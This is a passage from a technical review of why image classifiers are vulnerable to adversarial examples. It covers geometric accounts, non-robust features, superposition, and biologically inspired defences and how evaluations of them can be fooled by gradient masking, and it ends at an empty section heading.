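Shafahi and colleagues then showed that adding dimensions does not by itself make a problem harder. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height doubles the L2 length of the image, and they proved that it also exactly doubles the length of the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier. Ordinary networks did become much easier to fool on the larger digits, which the researchers attributed to weak training. They also compared digits of 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have almost the same number of dimensions (3,072). The CIFAR-10 classifiers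 were far more vulnerable, probably because photographs of animals and vehicles vary in more complicated ways than digits do.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how concentrated real images are, using photographs of seeds and food and a collection of AI-generated pictures. For each class, they estimated the volume of the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that would hold all the images, and wrote it as exp(−λn), where n is the number of dimensions. The theorem guarantees nothing at the perturbation sizes that fooled their networks unless λ is below roughly 0.0003. Their estimates ran from 0.66 to 2.97 and rose with resolution. They had 300 to 500 original images per class for the photographs and 1,100 for most classes of AI-generated pictures, and they generated most of the images they used by flipping, rotating and otherwise altering these originals. This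 probably understates the variety of real pictures, but hardly by a factor of thousands.

Concentrated classes guarantee that a robust classifier exists only if they also lie far enough apart, which the researchers consider impossible to check for real images. So they attacked 192 networks, each trained on one version of a dataset at a resolution between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. Fooling the networks generally took smaller changes at higher resolutions. For an adversarially trained network that classified seeds, the typical change per pixel value needed for a 90% success rate fell from about 4 steps out of 255 to about 1.7. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly larger changes than causing any error, and the difference shrank as resolution rose.

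High resolution therefore goes with vulnerability in practice, even though the theorems meant to explain this link don't apply. The researchers leave open whether the cause is how images are distributed or how networks are built.

### How much of image space counts as a cat

A newer account, published in 2026, focuses instead on how many different inputs a network would accept as an example of a class. Its proponents define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all inputs that the network labels "cat" with a probability above some threshold, and most of these inputs are not photographs.

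To sample the set, they start from an image of random values. They compute the gradient of the logarithm of the "cat" probability, change the image slightly in the direction that raises this probability, and reset any value that leaves the permitted range. They repeat this until the probability passes the threshold (80% for the ImageNet networks), then start again from a new random image. For CIFAR-10, they collected up to a million samples per class.

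They then asked in how many directions the samples vary. Statistical software can find a set of perpendicular directions in which the variation is uncorrelated, along with the variance λᵢ in each one. The participation ratio combines these variances into an effective number of dimensions:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20. If they vary in two directions with variances of 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates. The results for networks and for photographs of the same classes were very far apart:

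| Classifier | Numbers per image | Dimension of the network's set | Dimension of natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ImageNet network (ResNet-50) | 150,528 | more than 130,000 | about 20 |

A second estimator, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 24 for natural CIFAR-10 images. The samples from the standard networks look like pure noise to people.

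Volume can grow exponentially with dimension, so the researchers infer that networks classify exponentially more inputs as cats than people do. If the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction through image space, then every picture of a dog or an aeroplane lies close to it, and a small change is enough to move the picture into the set.

They illustrate this with a simple model. Let D be the number of dimensions of the space, and let the set be a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions and an effective radius of R. Its centre and the starting image are both random points in the cube. In any one direction, the squared gap between two random values is 1/6 on average. The set has no thickness in D − d of the directions, so nothing reduces the gap there. In the other d directions, the set's own extent covers some or all of it. The expected squared distance is therefore about

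(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²

For a 20-dimensional set in 3,072 dimensions, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509, which corresponds to a distance of 22.6. For a set that extends in all 3,072 dimensions, the first term is zero and the result depends on the set's size. On real networks, the measured squared distance fell from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. A value of 600 is more than the model predicts even for two random points (512), so the model is only a rough guide.

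The account predicts that more robust networks should have sets that are lower in dimension and further from any given image. The researchers tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracy from zero to more than 70%. Both predictions held, and networks trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern. In a few classes, the most robust networks produced samples that people could recognise. Their sets for "horse", "dog" and "deer" had between 80 and 140 dimensions, and samples from them looked like blurry versions of those animals.

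A correlation across 18 networks can't show that the high dimension causes the vulnerability. Robust networks are generally made robust by adversarial training, which might raise robustness and lower the dimension independently. A stronger test would reduce the dimension directly and see whether robustness rose. The measured distances are also much larger than those in real attacks. A squared distance of 600 is a length of about 24, but the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows a length of at most 1.7, and within that budget even a network with 71% robust accuracy mislabels 29% of images. An attack only has to move an image across a boundary between labels, and most successful attacks probably don't reach the region of confident answers that the researchers measured.

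The comparison with people is weaker still. The figure of 10 to 20 describes only photographs, but people would accept many other images as cats. They still see a cat surrounded by strong random noise, for example, and that noise adds many dimensions. One critic tried this informally and got about 250 dimensions for pictures that people can recognise, the same as for the most robust networks. When the critic started the network's sampling from plain single-colour images instead of noise, the participation ratio dropped to about 3, so part of the measured dimension must come from the random starting points. A high dimension also does not guarantee a large volume, since a set could run through all of image space in thin threads that pass close to every image but fill almost none of the space.

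### The eye has many inputs too

Each human eye has around 100 million light-sensitive cells, hundreds of times the number of inputs to any network described here. If a large number of inputs were enough to cause adversarial examples, people should be more vulnerable than networks.

This objection defeats the simplest version of the geometric explanation and also limits what the theorems can explain. Shafahi and colleagues' result holds for any way of dividing images among labels, including a person's. Because the limit applies to every classifier, it can't explain why one does so much worse than another.

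One reply is that people also have nearby errors, but nobody knows how to find them. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suggests this in discussing an experiment by Gaziv and colleagues. Random changes hardly affected people's answers, but changes of the same length computed on adversarially trained networks altered most of them. The linear classifier shows the same contrast between random and aligned changes. However, the changes in the experiment had a length of 30, while a change of length 0.024 was enough to fool the network on Ford and colleagues' panda photograph. At best, the experiment suggests that people and networks differ in degree.

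In Ford and colleagues' formula, the distance to the nearest error depends on how often a classifier errs in noise as well as on geometry. If the noise that causes a 1% error rate were ten times as strong for a person as for a network, and the boundary were equally flat for both, the person's nearest error would be ten times as far away. Experimenters can measure how people perform in noise, but they can't search for a person's nearest error, so they can't check this prediction.

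On the perceptual-manifold account, a classifier's vulnerability depends on how much of the input space it accepts under each label, rather than on the input's dimension, and people accept very little of that space. The best evidence for this is the samples, which a standard network confidently classifies as cats but people see as noise. The measured dimensions are disputed, but this difference between people and networks doesn't depend on them. It also doesn't explain why training produces networks that accept noise. In Tanay and Griffin's half-noise images, 5,000 of the 10,000 pixels were irrelevant, and a linear classifier learned to ignore them. Geometry doesn't explain why networks trained on photographs fail to do the same.

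## Explanations from the features that networks learn

The pixels that Tanay and Griffin's classifier learned to ignore were pure noise, so using them could not have made it more accurate. Photographs, however, may contain faint patterns that people overlook but that predict the label, and a network trained only for accuracy would learn to use them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial perturbations often work by changing such patterns.

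### Useful but fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

Here E is the average over the data. The feature is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image:

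E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. Suppose that y · f(x) averages 0.6 for both furriness and some faint pattern. If a perturbation within the budget can shift furriness by at most 0.1, its worst-case average is still 0.5. If the same budget can shift the faint pattern by 2, its worst-case average is −1.4, so on average the pattern indicates the wrong label. The two features are equally useful on unaltered pictures, so ordinary training does not favour either. Ilyas gives a similar example in Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning*. A floppy ear still indicates a dog after small pixel changes, but such changes can hide a faint pattern or make it resemble one from another class.

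### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether perturbations contain useful features. They trained an ordinary network, chose a target label for each training picture, perturbed the picture until the network gave it that label, and relabelled it with the target. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an L2 length of at most 0.5, too small to change what people see. The researchers then trained a new network on only the relabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

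In one version they chose the targets at random, so what people see in a picture is almost useless for predicting its new label. In the other, they gave each class a fixed wrong label, so all cats were labeled "deer", for example. The visible content then predicts the new label perfectly, but a network that learned this rule would classify every real cat as a deer.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
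|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a person who learned the classes from the shifted set would score close to zero. The new network was never trained on a picture of a cat labelled "cat", but it learned to recognise many real cats from pictures of other things perturbed towards "cat". The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. If they had exploited only quirks of the original network, the new one would have learned those quirks and failed the test.

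The result has held up. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the experiment to five collections of medical images. To a radiologist, the altered training images would look normal but mislabelled.

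Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse and removed the non-robust features from the training pictures. To rebuild each picture, they adjusted an unrelated one until it produced nearly the same values as the original in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a fairly robust network. This half of the evidence is weaker. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, robust accuracy was 42.2% at a budget of 3 out of 255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original photographs. At a budget of 8, it was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network that supplied the features. Crawford and colleagues found that non-robust features had come back. A training set doesn't determine how a network processes it, and the new network had apparently learned fragile patterns within the robust ones.

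### Adversarial examples with nothing to teach

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, with replies. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that some of the learning came from robust features. Perturbing a picture towards "dog" may make it very slightly more dog-like even to a person. When the labels are random, nothing else in the visible content predicts them, so a network could learn from this slight resemblance. Goh trained a linear classifier on provably robust features alone and reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 with the random-label set, a substantial part of the 63.3%. With the shifted-label set, the same method scored 6.8%, which is below chance. The shifted labels are therefore better evidence, although the network trained on them was less accurate.

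Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled pictures even when they are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training pictures that it labelled wrongly, with its wrong labels. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures reached 49.7% on the ordinary test. On this view, the labels pass on what the first network had learned, a process known as distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that this restated their own hypothesis, because a network can pass on useful features only if it has them. If the first network labels a horse on grass as a frog, the new network still learns from that label that green backgrounds often go with frogs.

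Nakkiran (2019) raised the most important objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, by building adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The method pushes one network towards the target label and ten similar networks towards the correct label. At a perturbation budget of 8 out of 255, these examples fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but a freshly trained network gave them the target label only 0.8% of the time. The corresponding figures for ordinary projected gradient descent were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment. A network trained on ordinary perturbations reached 23.7% accuracy on correctly labelled photographs, while one trained on the new perturbations reached 2.5%. This also answers Wallace, because both sets of labels agree with the attacked network's output, but a new network learns something useful from only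 one of them.

Nakkiran then built a task with no fragile patterns to learn. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But when a network was trained on 10,000 images until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 were enough to change its answer on almost every test image. A network whose training stopped after one pass through the data was robust.

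Engstrom and colleagues accepted these examples and said they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They claim that fixing bugs such as overfitting will not remove all of the vulnerability, because some of it comes from patterns that make networks more accurate.

To estimate how common each kind is, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether successful attacks on the original also affected the copies. About 40% of successful attacks barely changed the copies' output at a budget of 3, but only 14.5% did at a budget of 5 and 0.2% at a budget of 8. So bugs take smaller perturbations on average, but at the standard budget an ordinary attack nearly always changes patterns that all the copies use. Random crops, rotations and colour changes also separate the two kinds. After such changes,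 ordinary adversarial images at a budget of 16 kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while images made by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. A program that checks whether labels change under these edits would catch many of the bugs but miss most of the attacks that use features.

Non-robust features matter for human reviewers in two other situations. Nakkiran points out that the shifted-label result also works in reverse. An attacker who perturbs the training photographs but leaves their labels correct could make the trained network give a shifted, wrong label to 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and a person inspecting the training set would see normal photographs with the right labels. The second situation involves no attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which non-robust features mislead standard networks, while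 robust networks do better.

### Why perturbations transfer

If adversarial perturbations change patterns in the data, they should transfer to other networks, because networks trained on similar photographs will learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the shifted-label pictures made with one network, ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often when trained on ordinary pictures. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they hardly transfer and networks learn nothing from them.

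Transfer also depends on how the networks learn. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared training on labels with three methods that don't use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. They trained networks on pictures rebuilt to contain only robust or only non-robust features, then divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy with natural pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Perturbations transferred well between networks of different designs trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

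Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This conclusion doesn't contradict the relabelling result, since the shortcuts still predict the labels of new photographs. It also makes weak transfer to people less surprising, because people don't learn to see mainly from labelled pictures.

### Which patterns people leave out

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because networks use any pattern that predicts the label, and some of these patterns seem illegitimate only by human standards of which pictures look alike. This explains why networks use the patterns but not why people don't. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that human eyesight may not be sharp enough, or that people may be unable to take in fine patterns spread across a whole image. The small biases that Veerabadran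 and colleagues measured suggest that people are at least slightly sensitive to these patterns.

One well-known difference concerns texture. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made "cue-conflict" images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and collected about 49,000 answers from 97 people. The usual score is the shape bias:

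shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is the percentage of shape answers among answers that name either the shape or the texture. If a network names the shape on 20 images, the texture on 60 and something else on 20, its shape bias is 25%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports a shape bias of about 95% for people, whereas convolutional networks trained on ImageNet chose the texture more often than the shape. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures with altered textures, which increased their shape bias and made them better at handling distorted images.

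Later work has weakened the claim. One cue-conflict image combines the shape of an aeroplane with the "texture" of a clock, but a clock is hard to recognise without its outline, hands or numerals. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the texture cues often contain colours and pieces of shape, and that the icons people clicked to answer may have encouraged them to match shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also finds shape information in the texture cues. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the background texture while keeping the object's silhouette substantially raised the shape-bias scores of 86 unchanged networks. A network that answers "clock" may also have registered the aeroplane's shape. According to *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), the test measures which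 cue determines the answer when two conflict, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each.

Even if the texture bias is real, it can only be part of the answer. People see the texture in these images and still name the shape, but they hardly notice most adversarial perturbations. The bias is relevant to these perturbations because a small change to every pixel can alter a fine texture much more easily than an outline. Training can also shift the preference toward shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) does this by imitating how infants' vision develops.

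Fine detail is closer to what perturbations change. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry the overall layout (low spatial frequencies) to narrow ones that carry the detail (high spatial frequencies). In *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Haohan Wang and colleagues (2019) split pictures into low- and high-frequency parts and found that networks use the high-frequency part, which people can make little sense of. *Communications of the ACM* reports that filtering out this part made the networks less accurate.

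Subramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured the range of frequencies people and networks use to recognize images. They added noise at different frequencies and recorded how much it harmed recognition, since noise does harm only at frequencies the viewer uses. The networks' range was two to four times as wide as people's, so noise too fine or too coarse to bother people still disrupted the networks. Properties of this range accounted for 51% of the differences in shape bias between networks and 66% of the differences in robustness between adversarially trained ones.

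People's narrower range may help explain their robustness, but a narrow range can't be the only route to robustness, because adversarial training made networks more robust and widened their range further. The researchers leave open whether the range affects robustness at all or merely varies with it.

### Features that share space

Another group of explanations looks at how networks store features. Inside a network, a picture becomes a list of numbers, and a feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, yet ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 numbers. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, in directions that partly overlap. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, then measuring feature j gives

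aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i

Interference is the sum of what other active features add to the measurement of one feature because they overlap with it. It stays small in ordinary pictures because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 200 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, and a perturbation raises each of them by 0.05, they add 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the measurement of "cat", even though no cat has been added to the picture.

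In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when each one is active less often. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

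For ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks meant to separate internal signals into features, and these reconstructed the signals of more robust versions of the network more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but acknowledge that the measure is indirect and can't show how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

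Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which they could calculate the true label after any change to the input. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between features. The arrangement of features also determined whether attacks on one network worked on another. If the features occurred independently in the data, networks with different starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data led to nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98% transferred.

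The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last internal layer of networks that sort CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes, then used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would affect the classes it was not aimed at. When the layer had two dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89, but the network labelled only 58.7% of unaltered pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded, but overlap in the last layer explained little about them. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 without any narrowing. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. They did not measure how much it contributes in earlier layers.

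*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this account to non-robust features. Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which represented non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings, while ordinary training dropped none at two of them. The design makes this outcome likely, though, because the weak features had one-thirtieth of the strong ones' amplitude, so dropping a weak feature added only about 1/900 as much to the squared error as dropping a strong one. Whether adversarial training does the same in a full-sized image classifier is untested.

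### Too few examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the training method or type of model. Their proof uses artificial data in which the points in each class cluster around their own centre. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), the result for linear classifiers is that a fixed number of examples is enough for accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows with the square root of the input's dimension.

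Suppose a linear classifier receives 3,072 inputs, each averaging +1 or −1 depending on the class, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. If it uses one labelled example as its weights, each weight is mostly noise, but the errors largely cancel over thousands of inputs, and it labels about 98% of new examples correctly. An attacker can choose a perturbation that makes the errors add instead. Shifting every input by about 0.25 is then enough to reduce the average score, the weighted sum of the inputs, to zero. A classifier that used the true class averages as its weights would require a shift of 1. Averaging 100 examples to set the weights raises the required shift to 0.99, while accuracy can rise by only about two percentage points.

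Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments on standard image collections. The size of the gap for photographs in general is unclear, because the proof depends on how the data are distributed. For the same reason, the proof doesn't establish how much visual experience a person would need.

### Where the accounts conflict

The "features" and "bugs" explanations are compatible, since both Nakkiran's examples and the relabelling experiment are sound. The findings on texture and spatial frequency also fit the feature account, because they concern patterns that networks use and people don't. The account based on dimension fits too. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* treats reliance on non-robust features as another form of misalignment between networks and people, and a network that uses faint patterns as evidence of a cat would probably classify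 many noise-like images as cats.

The superposition explanation differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues on why a feature is fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a small change to the picture can reverse the feature, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. Gorton and Lewis can also explain the relabelling result, because a new network can learn from perturbations if they activate combinations of useful features. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to give a large network enough room to store its features without overlap and train it normally on the same photographs. If it became robust, superposition would be the main cause. Gorton and Lewis could not do this, and Stevinson and colleagues controlled the overlap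 only in the last layer.

The data-shortage argument conflicts with the feature account only if it means that more photographs alone would make ordinary networks robust. If non-robust features do predict the label, more examples would only confirm that. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem is about how many examples it takes to find a robust classifier, so it is compatible with the claim that ordinary training doesn't optimize for robustness. More data should still help against bugs caused by overfitting, like those in Nakkiran's black and white images.

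## What human vision does differently

A neural network usually receives each image as a sharp, still grid of pixels and processes it once. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, nerve cells respond noisily, and people can keep looking. To find out whether such differences explain human robustness, researchers have built them into networks one at a time and attacked those networks. Some of the attacks didn't take the added mechanism into account, so those tests are uninformative.

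### Uneven sharpness and eye movements

Cones, the cells that give people detailed colour vision, are densest at the centre of the retina. People therefore see sharply only where they are looking, and they keep moving their eyes to look elsewhere. Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, imitated this by sampling many pixels near a chosen fixation point and fewer further away. They trained a network on pictures sampled around random points, then tested it by averaging its scores over five set points, one in the middle and four towards the corners. In another design, they cut out four patches of different sizes around each point and shrank them all to the size of the smallest, to imitate cells in the visual cortex that cover areas of different sizes.

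The two designs improved accuracy by between 0 and about 30 percentage points against projected gradient descent and similar attacks, at budgets up to 0.02 (5 out of 255). One comparison network averaged its scores over ordinary crops, so seeing several parts of a picture doesn't explain the whole gain. The researchers also let the attack's gradients pass through the sampling step. But most of their attacks took only five steps, and the benefit disappeared at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was close to zero at a budget of 0.05 (13 out of 255), and an adversarially trained network did better.

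Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, suggest that people become robust partly by constantly seeing poor images at the edge of their vision. They trained networks on pictures that became blurrier and less colourful away from a fixation point. Across adversarial attacks and ordinary corruptions, these networks were up to 25% more accurate than networks trained on the original pictures.

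### Noise in early vision

In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues put a model of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, in front of ordinary convolutional networks. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes how the model's fixed filters respond to stripes of particular widths and angles, in the proportions that neuroscientists have measured in V1. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond to stripes in an exact position, and half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. Nerve cells don't respond identically each time they receive the same input, so the model then adds random noise that grows with the strength of the response.

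The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) calls the resulting gain in adversarial robustness remarkable. It also reports that removing the filters for fine detail made the model more robust to blur but less robust to white-box attacks, which use the model's own gradients. The white-box result counts against the idea that people are robust simply because they ignore fine detail.

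Noise can protect a network by masking the effect of a perturbation. Suppose a perturbation raises an internal response from 20 to 22. If the response to the unaltered picture already varies by about 5 from one showing to the next, 22 is within the normal range, and the later layers learn not to rely on such small differences. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found this kind of overlap between a noisy network's responses to clean and perturbed inputs, and showed that noise also protects networks that process sound. But noise also hides real differences between inputs, which reduces accuracy on clean ones.

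It is less clear how closely the filters have to match the brain. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) compared filters based on measurements of V1 with filters whose properties were spread evenly over the same range. The even spread reduced robustness to ordinary corruptions by 8.7% in relative terms, but this figure does not cover robustness to attacks.

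### Learning to see from blurred pictures

Babies start with blurred vision, weak colour vision and little sensitivity to contrast. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on pictures altered to imitate how all three develop from birth to age 25. Early in training, their program blurred each picture, faded its colours and deleted any wave patterns too weak for a viewer of the simulated age to detect. It gradually relaxed these limits as training went on. The researchers tested the finished network on sharp pictures.

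A network trained on less sharp pictures at first had 39% accuracy under projected gradient descent, compared with 11% for one trained on sharp pictures throughout. Contrast contributed more to this than blur or colour did. But the largest perturbation budget tested was 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 255-step pixel scale, and the standard budget of 8/255 is 31 times as large. Saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would mostly erase a change that small. The researchers also report better results against "black-box attacks", but these were random noise, not changes designed to fool the network. The experiment shows that early experience can affect robustness to changes far smaller than those people withstand.

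### Coupled cells in the retina

Light-sensitive cells in the retina are connected to their neighbours by gap junctions, channels that let electric current pass directly between cells. The current from cell j to cell i depends on the difference between their voltages:

I = g(Vⱼ − Vᵢ)

Here g is the conductance of the junction. A cell with a higher voltage than its neighbours loses current to them, so the network smooths out isolated spots of noise. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 milliseconds of this process for each picture and passed the peak voltages to a classifier.

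On grey versions of CIFAR-10 pictures, three classifiers with this filter kept between 44% and 68% accuracy when projected gradient descent could change each pixel by up to 0.03, or about 8 out of 255. Simpler ways of cleaning up the picture, such as JPEG compression, left accuracy at about 10%. When the researchers also trained the classifiers on pictures with random black and white dots, two of them reached 83% and 85% under attack, close to their accuracy of about 89% on unaltered pictures.

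However, the researchers had computed the perturbations as if the filter weren't there. When they rewrote the filter so that gradients could pass through it, the attacks succeeded. They suggest that the real retina might still benefit, because the cortex sends no signals back to it. But an attacker computes gradients from equations and doesn't need those signals, so anyone with accurate equations for the whole visual system could attack it in the same way.

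### How a defence can hide its gradients

Yue and colleagues' filter is an example of gradient masking, where a model's gradients don't point towards nearby errors that still exist. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change can still push many pixels over a rounding threshold and alter the label. Randomness can also hide gradients, because they change each time the model runs.

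Human eyes constantly make tiny involuntary movements called microsaccades, and even the smallest of these shifts the image by at least the finest detail that people can see. These movements are usually explained as a way to stop the image from fading. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed that they also make vision more robust, and drew on this idea to defend a classifier. Their classifier receives four copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, each with random noise and small random changes in position, contrast and colour.

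Extra classifiers also use the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves predictions from earlier layers at "dog". A voting rule called CrossMax adjusts the scores so that no single layer or label can dominate, then gives each label its third-highest score among the layers, so fooling one layer very strongly is not enough. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, under RobustBench's standard attacks and without adversarial training. When they attacked the model without limiting the size of the changes, the changes looked like the target class to people, which they took as further evidence of robustness.

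Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, suspected gradient masking. They plotted the loss around a picture and found a spiky surface that became much smoother when they switched off the defense's randomness. They also altered the model's last layer so that every picture had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to show that the model had no such errors.

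They then designed an attack for this particular defence. CrossMax uses only one layer's score for each label, and a small step can change which layer that is, so its gradients are a poor guide. The researchers therefore computed perturbations on a copy that simply averaged the layers' scores, and used them against the real model. To deal with the randomness, they averaged the gradient over up to 100 random runs. If the errors in these gradients are independent, that makes them ten times smaller. The table shows the accuracy that remained on 100 test pictures as they added each improvement, with a budget of 8 out of 255:

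| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| RobustBench's standard attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations made on the averaging copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The first version of this re-evaluation had a bug that let the total change reach 160 instead of the limit of 8. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture. Fort (2025) identified the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, and the table gives the corrected results. Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence within the limit and measured a preliminary robust accuracy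 of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. That is better than Zhang and colleagues' figure for the weaker version, but less than half of the 48% first reported.

Some of the successful attacks also fooled people. At a lecture, Fort showed two pictures altered within the standard budget, along with a short list of labels. Most of the audience took the house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the model had. Two selected pictures can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that a budget of 8 doesn't always preserve the content of such small images. Zhang and colleagues also found perturbations that looked like the target class, in a model that had proved only slightly robust. Perturbations that look like the target class are therefore weak evidence that a model is as robust as people.

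### Longer looks and feedback

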